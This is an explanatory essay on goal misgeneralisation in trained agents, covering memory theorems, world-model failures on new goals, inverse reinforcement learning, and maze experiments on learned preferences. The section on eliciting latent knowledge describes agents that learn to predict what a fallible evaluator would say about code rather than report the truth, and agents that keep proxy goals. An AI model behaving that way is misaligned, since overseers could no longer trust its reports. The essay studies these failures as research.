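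### What the agent's memory must contain

An agent can treat two domains alike if the same action is good enough in both. The first theorem concerns two domains that require different actions at the same state. If every near-optimal policy is likely to pass through that state, a near-optimal agent's memory there must differ between the two domains.

To put a number on the difference, let ε be the most regret the agent has for any goal in any domain. Let ρ be the minimum probability of reaching the shared state, t₁ and t₂ the steps at which the agent reaches it in the two domains, and Δ the least that a wrong action there costs. If M₁ and M₂ are the probability distributions of the agent's memory at those moments, then

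TV(M₁, M₂) ≥ 1 − ε/(ργ^t₁Δ) − ε/(ργ^t₂Δ)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

Suppose an agent always reaches a fork at step 5 in both domains, so ρ = 1 and t₁ = t₂ = 5. Let γ = 0.9, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.05. Discounting reduces a loss at step 5 to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, of its size, so the agent can choose wrongly at most 0.05/0.59, or about 8.5%, of the time. With the goal "up", it must choose "up" at least 91.5% of the time in the normal domain and at most 8.5% of the time in the swapped one. The goal is the same in both domains, so only the agent's memory can account for the difference. The two memory distributions must therefore differ by at least 0.83. If the two domains were equally likely, someone who could read the memory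 could guess which one the agent was in correctly at least 91.5% of the time.

The guarantee gets weaker later in the episode. If the agent reaches the fork at step 20, the minimum distance falls to about 0.18, because a late mistake reduces the discounted reward so little that an agent can make it often and still have low regret.

The theorem also implies a limit on what any agent can achieve. If nothing before the fork reveals the domain, the agent's memory at the fork has the same distribution in each domain, so the agent must choose wrongly at least half the time in one of them. In the example, its regret in that domain is at least 0.5 × 0.59, or about 0.30.

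An agent in ForkWorld can't tell which domain it is in when it first reaches the fork, because the corridor needs only horizontal moves, which work the same way in both domains. It has to guess which way to go. One vertical move then reveals the domain, and the agent can turn back if it guessed wrong. It can reach the correct end every time, but not always by the shortest route, so no agent in ForkWorld has regret low enough for the theorem to apply. The experiments illustrate the idea behind the theorem but don't test its bound.

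### Recovering the dynamics from memory

An agent could tell two domains apart by storing a single label, without storing anything about what its actions do. The second theorem gives conditions under which someone could use the agent's memory to recover the transition probabilities at its current state.

The theorem requires an extra set of goals that test single steps, such as "be one cell above the fork after the next move". The value of choosing "up" for this goal is the probability that "up" moves the agent up. The theorem also requires the memory to be value-sufficient, meaning that after any history that could occur, one can use the memory to calculate the value of every action for every test goal with an error of at most ε_val. If the test goals capture the relevant features of the next state to within ε_span, there is a decoder with error at most 2(ε_val + ε_span). With perfect test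 goals and values accurate to within 0.05, the recovered probabilities are accurate to within 0.1. Yamin and colleagues add that if planning is not too sensitive to small errors in the dynamics, one can also use the recovered dynamics to plan for the agent's ordinary goals.

This theorem assumes much of what it proves. A memory that gives the value of "be one cell above the fork after the next move" already contains the probability in question, and an agent can be good at its ordinary goals without such a memory. The theorem by Richens and colleagues is more surprising because it starts from the agent's success at goals and assumes nothing about its memory.

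### What the ForkWorld agents remembered

Yamin and colleagues trained each type of agent eight times, for 5,000 episodes per run. Some agents had no memory, some saw their last three observations and the actions between them, and some had a recurrent network, which updates an internal summary at every step. For comparison, they told two other types of agent which domain they were in.

After training, they fitted a simple classifier to predict the domain from each network's internal activity at the fork. They also trained a decoder to predict the next cell from that activity and the agent's action. The table compares the decoder's error rate with that of always guessing the most common next cell.

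| Agent | Success rate | Classifier accuracy on later visits to the fork | Decoder error at the fork (error from guessing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% | 28% (28%) |
| Last three observations, with actions | 88% | 97% | 33% (47%) |
| Recurrent, observations only | 75% | 97% | 17% (46%) |
| Recurrent, observations and actions | 78% | 100% | 28% (48%) |
| No memory, told the domain | 100% | not reported | 0% (50%) |
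| Recurrent, told the domain | 78% | not reported | 0% (52%) |

On the first visit to the fork, the classifier was right 48% of the time, no better than chance. On later visits it was almost always right for agents with memory, so one vertical move was enough to reveal the domain. First visits help explain the decoder's remaining errors for these agents, because their memory did not yet hold anything that could predict where a vertical move would lead.

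The agent without memory did worse than the 50% it could have achieved by always choosing the same arm. It often hesitated at the fork or went back into the corridor until time ran out. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to contradictory training signals, because the same action at the fork was right in some episodes and wrong in others. The theorem explains why this agent could not do well, but not why it did worse than guessing.

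A recurrent agent that was told the domain also succeeded only 78% of the time, perhaps because it was harder to train. The recurrent agents' shortfall is therefore not good evidence that the domain was hard to infer.

### Hidden changes beyond the fork

Larger experiments support the idea that an agent needs memory when a hidden change alters what it should do. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025) trained agents on recordings without rewards, then gave them new tasks as reward functions. The agents controlled simulated walking and running bodies. In the training recordings, the bodies' mass and damping were 0.5 or 1.5 times their usual values.

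At the usual mass and damping, which lie within the trained range, agents without memory matched a fully informed reference agent in two of three environments. When mass and damping doubled, they fell short of it in all three. Agents with a recurrent memory matched or beat every other method in all six cases. Showing an agent its last four observations and actions usually lowered its score, although a similar method had worked well in ForkWorld.

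In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) changed the positions of walls and doors. A standard agent trained on recordings from many layouts learned an average of what it should do in each. If the agent should turn left at a position in one layout and right at the same position in another, an averaged policy can get stuck against a wall. In a four-room environment, the agent scored 0.25 even on layouts from training, and 0.15 on new ones.

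Telling the agent which layout it was in raised its score on the training layouts to 0.90, but the agent scored only 0.10 on new layouts, whose labels meant nothing to it. The best method instead inferred the layout from a short recording of random exploration and scored 0.61 on new layouts. The agent needed the recording because it could not have inferred a new layout without some experience of it.

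### How a new goal leads to unfamiliar situations

A new goal can cause similar trouble even when the environment stays the same. Suppose the coin is in cell 5, the middle of the nine-cell corridor, and an expert fetches it many times from both ends. The recordings include every cell and steps in both directions, but the expert always steps right in cells 1 to 4 and left in cells 6 to 9.

Suppose someone trains a network on these recordings as a world model. A model that always predicts "one cell closer to the coin", whatever the action, makes no errors on the recordings. But if the new goal is a lamp in cell 1 and the agent is in cell 3, the agent needs to predict where a step left will take it. The model wrongly predicts cell 4.

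*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan et al., 2026) tests for this problem in four simulated environments. It uses world models trained on expert runs at one task to plan for eight new tasks with the same physics. In Push-T, for example, the expert pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The new tasks include Avoid-T, where the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block, and Stack-T and Push-T Antigoal, where it has to push the block into other positions.

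The researchers compared each position, angle and action in the new tasks with those in training. Nearly all the individual values fell within the training range and in regions where training data were common, but their combinations were much rarer. In Push-T, for example, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it, whereas Avoid-T often requires it to move elsewhere.

A planning program proposed 300 sequences of actions, used the world model to predict where each would lead after 25 steps, and refined the best ones over 30 rounds. It then carried out the resulting plan. The table shows how often the agent reached its goal.

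| World model | Push-T | Avoid-T | Stack-T | Push-T Antigoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 84.7% | 27.3% | 46.0% | 56.7% |
| DINO-WM | 74.0% | 11.3% | 40.7% | 42.0% |
| DriftWorld | 43.3% | 0% | 19.3% | 14.0% |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 84.7% | 85.3% | 32.0% | 50.7% |
| Predictor given exact positions | 92.7% | 100% | 70.7% | 81.3% |

The first four models work from images. Three of them did far worse on Avoid-T, although it requires only moving around the block. The exception was the Sensorimotor World Model, which was also trained to infer the action taken between two images. This training encourages it to track the effects of actions, but it still did much worse on the two new pushing tasks.

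Nam and colleagues found signs that a model can learn to neglect actions. When they kept the situation the same and varied the action, the model's predictions changed less in places where the expert nearly always did the same thing. But this can't be the whole explanation for Avoid-T, because the predictor in the last row also trained on expert runs and succeeded every time. Training on expert runs can therefore lead a model to neglect actions, but it doesn't always. Part of the problem was probably visual, since an agent and a block can each be in a familiar place and still form an unfamiliar picture together.

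Exact positions helped less when the agent had to handle objects. The same type of predictor succeeded 74.0% of the time at inserting a peg but only 16.7% at extracting one. A model can reuse what it learned in open space because a given movement has much the same effect everywhere, but when objects touch, the effect depends on exactly how they meet. DINO-WM's success rate, however, rose from 60.0% to 88.7% when the task changed from moving a cube to moving the robot's hand without the cube.

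Average prediction error was a poor indicator of these failures. LeWorldModel's error over five steps was only 1.42 times as high on Avoid-T as on Push-T, but its success rate was about two thirds lower.

These are capability failures, because the planning program had the new goal and searched for a way to reach it, but they could look like goal misgeneralisation. If a faulty prediction led the agent towards the block in Avoid-T, an observer might conclude that it was still trying to push the block. Examining the world model's predictions for different actions from the same position would help to distinguish the two kinds of failure.

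### Filling the gaps in experience

More expert runs are an inefficient remedy, because they mostly repeat the same choices. Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026) measure how much knowing the action helps to predict the next state in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*. Knowing the action doesn't help at all in the recordings of the coin in cell 5, because the agent's cell already determines its action. They argue that unless a model has some other basis for extrapolating, its training data must show what happens when the agent acts differently.

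Their method rewards a data-collecting agent for reaching situations that are rare in the existing data and for trying actions whose results can be told apart. In a simulated robot task, a world model trained on 3,000 expert demonstrations plus 500 episodes collected this way predicted how commands would move the robot's hand about as well as one trained on 300,000 expert episodes.

Gaps in experience also cause errors in new environments. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks and found that its errors were concentrated in situations rare in the data. Such a model may reconstruct an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from training, so any plan starts from the wrong map. One warning sign is disagreement between predictions that start from different random noise, which a program can check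 without knowing the right answer. Hansen and Wang used such signals to choose where to collect more data, and adapted their model to entirely new environments with as few as 50 recorded attempts.

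## Why correct feedback can leave the goal undetermined

More experience can correct an agent's predictions because a faulty prediction eventually leads to an error that training can use, but a wrong goal may never lead to such an error. In the nine-cell corridor, "fetch the coin" and "go right to the end" earn the same reward at every step, so training has nothing to correct. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a wrong goal can go uncorrected even when an agent understands its environment completely and receives perfect feedback.

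### Two objectives with the same best policies

Their proof treats an environment as a causal model of how the world works plus an objective that scores the results. Moving the coin or lengthening the corridor changes the causal model and so creates a new environment. An agent is robustly capable at an objective over a set of environments if it follows an optimal policy for that objective in each, which means its regret is always zero.

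A set of training environments has goal-environment ambiguity between two objectives if both objectives have exactly the same best policies in every environment in the set. The training corridor is ambiguous between reaching the coin and being at the right-hand end, because the best policy for either is to take four steps right.

Ambiguity does harm when the two objectives show what Friedl and colleagues call substantial divergence. An objective diverges substantially from the intended one if, in some environment, every policy that is best for it does very badly at the intended one. When the coin moves to cell 2, an agent whose objective is to be at the right-hand end gets a return of 0 on the coin objective, while the best possible return is 0.81. The definition sets no threshold for "very badly", but 0 out of a possible 0.81 would meet any reasonable one.

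The central lemma applies to training methods that may produce any agent that is robustly capable in the training environments. If those environments are ambiguous between the intended objective and a substantially divergent proxy, such a method may produce an agent whose goal misgeneralises. The proof has four steps.

1. Imagine an agent that follows a best policy for the proxy in every possible environment, such as one that always goes to the right-hand end.
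2. In each training environment, the agent's policy is best for the proxy. Because of the ambiguity, it is also best for the intended objective.
3. The agent is therefore robustly capable at the intended objective throughout training, so the method may produce it.
4. Because of the divergence, there is an environment where this agent does very badly at the intended objective. It cannot be a training environment, since the agent does perfectly in all of those. The agent is still fully competent there, but at the proxy.

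Most of the conclusion follows directly from the premise that a method may produce any capable agent. If a bad agent is among the capable ones, the method may produce it. The lemma also shows that better feedback, longer training and a more knowledgeable agent do not rule out the bad agent.

Even a single training corridor with the coin in cell 2 would remove the exact ambiguity, because an agent heading for the end would no longer be perfect in training. But real agents aren't perfect in training either, so they can keep a proxy that sometimes fails, as some CoinRun agents did when a few training levels had the coin elsewhere.

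### What is true and what the checker would say

Friedl and colleagues developed the lemma to study eliciting latent knowledge, a problem posed in 2021 by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The problem is how to train an AI to report honestly on things that are "latent", meaning that the people asking cannot observe them directly. For example, suppose an AI predicts what some cameras will show, and certain actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The AI may have the information that the cameras are compromised, and its developers want it to tell them.

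A simpler example is an agent that learns to say whether code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, which are easy enough that every label is right. After training, the agent receives code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. It may have learned to say whether the code is correct, or to say what the engineer would say. Both policies give the same answers throughout training, but they disagree on the code with subtle bugs, where people most need help.

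Adding harder code to the training set can make matters worse. Suppose there are 90 easy pieces of code, plus 10 with a type of bug that the engineer always misses and so labels "correct". An agent that reports whether code is correct agrees with 90 of the 100 labels, while one that predicts the engineer agrees with all 100. Friedl and colleagues proved that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, meaning mistakes the agent can predict from what it sees, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. If the engineer instead mislabelled one piece in twenty at random, the agent's best guess at the label would still be the truth.

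With only the 90 easy pieces, the two agents tie, and the impossibility theorem applies. The theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and that the training method does not favour any of the agents that are robustly capable in training over the others. Then the method may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator rather than one that is honest. This follows from the lemma, with "match the truth" as the intended objective and "match the evaluator" as the proxy.

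An honest answer here means the one the agent considers most probable, even if it is false. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy is honest but occasionally wrong. Friedl and colleagues proved that the difference between honest and true answers disappears for agents that are capable enough and have enough information, so rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones for these agents. Problems arise when the agent leaves the training environments.

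The theorem covers only questions about the value of a particular variable, such as whether the code is correct, and the agent has to give one answer instead of a list of probabilities. It also assumes that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables. Dropping that assumption would probably make the problem harder. Friedl and colleagues point out that it isn't clear what an honest answer would be to a question about something absent from the agent's model of the world.

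### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The same ambiguity appears when someone watches an agent and tries to work out what it wants. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced this problem in 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning. They saw that infinitely many rewards can fit the same behaviour in a given environment, so most later methods used rules of thumb to pick one.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that some of this ambiguity is harmless and that experiments can remove the rest. Suppose four places are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 to an agent. Subtracting 1 from each value and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and an agent with these values would act the same way in every environment. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability. The term also covers rewards that are the same everywhere, which fit any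 behaviour because they give the agent no reason to prefer one action to another.

Experimental unidentifiability is the kind that matters for goal misgeneralisation. In one of their examples, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also place a smaller value on square y, which lies on the way. Moving the walls so that x is far away and y is close can distinguish the two explanations, because an agent that values both may then settle for y.

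An experimenter who could build any environment from a fixed set of states would need few experiments to measure how much an agent values each state. With eight states, the experimenter puts them in pairs and lets the agent either stay in one state or move to the other. One experiment can include four of these choices, so three experiments find the agent's favourite state and three more find its least favourite. For each other state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble between the favourite and the least favourite. If the agent starts to prefer the gamble when its chance of the favourite reaches 30%, the state is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 (least favourite) to 1 (favourite). Each experiment halves the range of possible values for all these states at once, so seven experiments find every value to within 0.01.

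That makes 13 experiments, and 1,024 states would need only 27. The number of experiments grows in proportion to log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

Amin and Singh did not think anyone could control an agent's world so completely, so they also simulated an experimenter who could only put up walls in a 10×10 grid. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. After a single maze, even the best method misjudged some square by more than 5. It worked well to add mazes one at a time, choosing each to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible. A follow-up, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), also used several tasks to resolve the ambiguity, with the aim of generalising to new ones.

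This is encouraging for CoinRun, where anyone can move the coin and watch what the agent does, but less so for the code-checking agent. An informative test of that agent needs code that the engineer would misjudge, and the developers must know the right answer some other way, for example by planting the bugs themselves. This would expose an agent that predicts the engineer's judgement, but not one that predicts what someone who knew about the planted bugs would say.

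### The same behaviour as skill or as incompetence

Amin and Singh's method also assumes that the agent behaves optimally. Without that assumption, an agent that walks away from the coin might not have the coin as its goal, or might have that goal and be very bad at achieving it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot determine an agent's goal. They were concerned with people, whose choices are often irrational, but the argument applies to any agent. They describe an agent as a reward plus a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy and has to split it into a reward and a planner.

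The table gives four ways to split the policy "go right to the end".

| What the agent wants | How it plans | What happened when the coin moved |
|---|---|---|
| To be at the right-hand end | It chooses the best action | Its goal misgeneralised |
| The coin | It goes right whatever it wants | Its capability failed |
| Nothing | It goes right whatever it wants | It had no goal that could misgeneralise |
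| To be anywhere but the right-hand end | It chooses the worst action | It failed at a goal nobody gave it |

All four rows predict the same behaviour in every corridor, so moving the coin again or lengthening the corridor cannot distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the general case by pairing an arbitrary reward with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed policy. This pair fits the behaviour perfectly, so every reward is compatible with what was observed.

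Armstrong and Mindermann showed that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, does not justify rejecting the last three rows, though most people would reject them as contrived. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour are enough to generate the policy, so together they can't be much simpler than the policy. The explanation "wants nothing and follows this policy" is hardly longer than a description of the policy, so it is always among the simplest. Reversing both the reward and the planner, as the last row does to the first, also leaves an explanation about equally simple.

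They also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is usually more complex than the contrived ones. To describe a real shopper, it would have to include facts such as how much an irrelevant number changes the price the shopper will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. This claim is a conjecture, and it seems weaker for a simple trained agent. In the corridor, "wants to be at the right-hand end and chooses well" is also a short description, so the reasonable and contrived explanations are closer to equally simple.

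Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what agents are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions. Observation alone cannot supply them. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must share some of these assumptions. The agents-and-devices calculation has one built in, because it assigns a very low probability to an agent that wants the coin and keeps walking away from it. The measure of capability that a commenter suggested under Mikulik's note also needs one, because it starts by inferring a reward from behaviour.

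### What tuning can add

Developers have a trained agent's training record, and they can copy the agent and train it a little further to see what changes. If the corridor agent fetches the coin everywhere after a few episodes with the coin in random places, this suggests that it could already walk to a coin and had been going somewhere else.

Research on measuring what AI models can do gives some support to this kind of test. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared techniques for bringing out models' capabilities. They recommended fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task) as the preferred method where possible.

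A sceptic could reply that the tuned agent is just another policy, which can also be split into a goal and a planner in countless ways. Perhaps the agent always wanted the coin, and the extra episodes repaired its planner. Ruling this out requires assuming that a little training can redirect a skill but cannot create it. Developers can test that assumption by training a fresh network on the same few episodes. If the fresh network learns nothing useful, the original agent must already have had most of the skill.

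This reply doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because it still relies on an assumption. But the assumption is now about how networks learn, so experiments can support or undermine it. The theorem is a good reason to distrust anyone who infers an agent's goal directly from its behaviour, but not to treat all four rows of the table as equally believable.

### Predicting behaviour when the goal is known

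Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what the agent will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much the observer can still infer about the agent's behaviour.

They assume that the agent chooses whatever its own model of the world predicts will work best. They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of each decision in the training environment. The observer sees those results but not the model.

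The running example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients had a certain blood pressure. Among them, A always worked and B worked half the time. The AI now has to treat people who also take a second drug, which gives everyone that blood pressure.

For the 40% who would have had this blood pressure anyway, nothing has changed. For the other 60%, the training data cover how well the treatments worked at their old blood pressure but not at the new one. The AI's model might predict that a treatment will now work for any share of them, from none to all. It may therefore expect A to work for between 40% and 100% of patients, and B for between 20% and 80%. The AI could estimate that A is anywhere from 40 percentage points worse than B to 80 points better, so the observer cannot rule out either choice.

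The answer would be different if 90% of the training patients had that blood pressure, with the same results among them. The AI would have to expect A to work for at least 90% of patients and B for at most 55%, so it would choose A. If no training patients had it, the observer would know nothing about the AI's preference. The method is therefore informative when the new environment makes a familiar condition more common, but not when the condition is completely new.

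Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions one at a time. If the AI's model may be slightly wrong about the training environment, in their example the worst case for A falls from 40 points behind B to 55 points behind. Watching the AI in several environments narrows the range. If the AI learns that something about the patients has changed but not what, the observer can make no prediction, however much training behaviour they have seen.

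The relaxation most relevant to goal misgeneralisation concerns an AI that has adopted a proxy, such as its own notion of health. Suppose that in training, patients who are healthy by the intended measure are also healthy by the AI's notion at least 90% of the time. The observer can then still guarantee that the AI considers A no more than 64 points worse than B. The observer needn't know how the proxy and the intended measure are related in the new environment, because the calculation allows for the worst case. But without an assumption about how they are related in training, the observer can't make this guarantee.

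Friedl and colleagues' lemma leaves the goal undetermined even when the agent's model of the world is perfect. Bellot and colleagues give an example in which the goal is known but the choice of treatment is still undetermined. When a tester sees a surprising choice in a new environment, the cause may therefore be an unintended goal or an unexpected belief about what the treatments do.

### Training is not indifferent

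The easiest premise to dispute is that training is indifferent between capable agents. Real training starts from a particular kind of network and adjusts it in a particular way, which makes some policies much easier to reach than others. Friedl and colleagues state in their abstract that no training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. Their theorem is weaker than this, because it also assumes indifference. A method that uses only the agent's answers might still produce an honest agent every time because of how the agent's network learns.

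In CoinRun, however, the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained generally ran to the end of the level once they moved the coin, even though the coin and the end had been equally good goals throughout training. Training seems to have favoured the proxy goal of reaching the end, which is a worse result than an even split between the two goals.

A preference for simple goals does not by itself explain why training would produce the intended one. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses an implicit bias towards simple models in some learning algorithms, but finds that the usual account does not explain why such a bias should be good. Simplicity also depends on the language of description. According to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), any preference can count as a preference for simplicity, because one can always invent a code that gives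 the favoured options the shortest names. If a network has a probability of 1/2 of learning "reach the coin" and 1/8 of learning "go right", there is a code in which "reach the coin" takes one bit to describe and "go right" takes three. If the probabilities were reversed, a code built the same way would make "go right" the simpler goal. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) similarly concludes that identifying a particular bias can only be the start of an explanation.

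So developers have to find out what bias training has, not just that it has one, and researchers have begun to do this. Brown and Young model agents' goals from their training history, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that, in an idealised limit, one training method is robust to goal misgeneralisation but the standard method is not.

Under Friedl and colleagues' definition, a method is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. A method with a strong bias towards honesty would therefore still fall under the theorem unless the developers knew that the bias excluded the dishonest agent. However, the theorem only rules out certainty. A method that produced an honest agent in 999 runs out of 1,000 would be consistent with it and extremely useful. But to establish that figure, the developers would have to recognise the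 one dishonest agent, which means testing it on questions that they can answer correctly and their evaluator gets wrong.

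## Maze agents trained on one goal after another

An agent that trains only on red crosses might learn to go for red things or for crosses, a kind of ambiguity that Friedl and colleagues studied. The agent's earlier training might determine which it learns. If it had already learned to fetch red diamonds, it could find the crosses by their colour and learn very little about their shape.

Brown and Young tested whether effects like this are regular enough to predict. They trained agents on one or two goals in sequence, measured what the agents preferred in mazes unlike those from training, and built a model that predicts these preferences from the training history.

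### Coloured shapes in small mazes

Each maze is an 8×8 grid in which every cell has a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent sees the maze as a 128×128-pixel colour image and can move up, down, left or right. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal object and loses 0.1 points for every other step. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 200 steps. Every episode uses a new maze.

There are 12 goal objects, one for each combination of three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Each stage of training lasts 3 million steps and uses one goal object. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 objects, then trained copies of each agent on each of the eight red or black objects. They left out blue second goals because red and blue each occupy a single colour channel of the image, so the results for blue would have repeated those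 for red.

This gave 12 one-stage agents and 96 two-stage agents. The patterns described below come from these 108 agents, whose training mazes never contained more than one object. For the prediction method, the experimenters trained another 190 agents with distractors, which are visible objects that earn no reward, and the method uses all 298 agents.

Every test maze contained two objects. The experimenters added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. That made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the experimenters recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

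### Turning choices into scores

To summarise an agent's choices, Brown and Young used the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rank players. Each object gets a score V, and the probability that the agent picks object A over object B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A 200-point lead means that the agent picks A 76% of the time, and a 400-point lead means 91%. "Neither" is treated as another object, with its score fixed at zero. If an agent reaches A in 60 episodes, B in 20 and neither in 20, then A beats both B and "neither" by 60 to 20, while B and "neither" draw.

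Scores can describe an agent only if its choices are consistent. If an agent picks A over B 76% of the time and B over C 76% of the time, it would have to pick A over C 91% of the time for scores to describe it. No set of scores could describe an agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses.

The experimenters split each agent's 276 pairs into four groups, fitted scores to three of them, and used the scores to predict which object in each remaining pair the agent reached more often. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right 89.73% of the time on average across the larger set of 298 agents, compared with 50% for guessing.

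Training never required this consistency. The 108 agents without distractors never had to choose between two objects in training, so they could have dithered between them or had circular preferences without losing any reward.

However, a network would also be coherent in this sense if it responded strongly to crosses and weakly to anything red, and steered towards whatever gave the strongest response. So the result shows that a ranking summarises most of what these agents do in new mazes, but not that they represent a goal or plan how to reach it.

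### What the agents came to value

The score for a colour or shape is the average score of all the objects that have it. On this measure, shape usually outweighed colour. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. Diamonds were an exception, since the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a slight preference for diamonds. The cross was the strongest feature. Black was the weakest, perhaps because the walls are also black.

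Earlier studies had found a similar bias towards shape in convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network these agents use. The bias doesn't hold for every pair of objects. Most of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line.

Values from the first stage also persisted after the second. One agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. It came to value crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, even after 3 million steps without reward for either. The second stage contained no blue objects or diamonds, so these preferences never reduced the agent's reward and there was no training pressure to remove them.

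An old value could also stop a new one from forming. When an agent trained on a red diamond was then trained on a red cross, it came to value red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. It already went to red objects, so it could find the new goal by colour, and training had little to correct. The learning curves fit this explanation. Performance often dropped when the goal changed and then quickly recovered, but it didn't drop at all in some cases where the new goal had a feature the agent already pursued.

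Psychologists call this effect blocking. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

Blocking makes the order of training matter. If the red cross comes first, the agent learns to value crosses before anything can block that learning, and it later partly ignores the diamond's shape. Two agents can therefore train on the same two goals for the same length of time and end up with different preferences. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the two goals shared neither colour nor shape.

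### Simulating training with ten hidden numbers

Each agent's network has 4.8 million parameters. The prediction method, called latent policy gradients, replaces them with ten hidden variables, as many as there are colours and shapes.

1. Ten numbers, φ, describe each object, with a 1 for each colour or shape it has and a 0 for the rest. A red cross has a 1 for red and a 1 for cross.
2. The object's value is v = φ · Sw. Here w is the list of hidden variables, and S is a table of numbers called the saliency matrix. S makes some features quicker to learn than others, and lets learning about one feature change the value of another.
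3. Values determine choices. With objects A and B in the maze, the predicted probability of reaching A is e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
4. A simulation of training changes w. In each stage it takes 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases J = p + τh(p). Here p is the probability of reaching the stage's goal, h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) measures how random the choice is, and τ sets how much randomness remains. A second stage starts from the w that the first one left behind.
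5. An outer loop compares the predictions with what the real agents did, and adjusts S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the error. These come to 57 numbers, which all the agents share.

Without a distractor, J is highest when the goal's value equals 1/τ. The fitted τ was 0.698, which gives a value of 1.43 and an 81% chance of reaching the goal. A stage that runs to completion makes the smallest change to w that brings the goal's value to 1.43.

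This is enough to reproduce blocking. If every feature starts at zero and learning about one feature never affects another, any value the goal still lacks is divided between its colour and its shape in proportion to their strengths. The fitted strengths are 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
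| Red diamond only | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.01 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

In the third row, the red cross is already worth 0.80 when the second stage begins, because it is red. Only 0.63 is missing, and two thirds of that goes to the cross, which ends up with less than half the value it has in the first row. The diamond's value stays at 0.63 because the second stage never involves it.

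The last two rows differ only in the order of training. Given a blue cross and a blue diamond, the agent in the third row picked the diamond in 55% of the episodes where it reached either, and the agent in the fourth row picked the cross in 63%.

### How good the predictions were

Brown and Young scored the predictions by their KL divergence from the agents' choices. This is the sum of p log(p/q) over the three outcomes, where p is the observed frequency and q the predicted probability. A perfect prediction scores 0. If an agent reaches A 60% of the time, B 20% and neither 20%, a prediction of 50%, 25% and 25% scores 0.02, and a prediction of one third each scores 0.15.

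The table gives average scores, where lower is better, on agents not used in the fitting. The "two-stage" column comes from models fitted only to one-stage agents, and the "distractors" column from models fitted only to agents that trained without distractors.

| Model | Held-out quarter of training histories | Two-stage | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
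| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Adds values for combinations of features | 0.164 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| Features never affect one another | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probability for each outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The two-stage column has the most impressive results. A model fitted only to agents trained on one goal predicted the preferences of agents trained on two, with about half the error of the equal-probability baseline. The model that used only the last stage did much worse, as one would expect if early values persist.

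Order mattered less than the diamond and cross example suggests, since ignoring it barely raised the error. This is probably partly because the two goals had nothing in common for 48 of the 96 two-stage agents in the first analysis, and were identical for another eight. Brown and Young also suspect that their model doesn't yet fully capture the effects of order.

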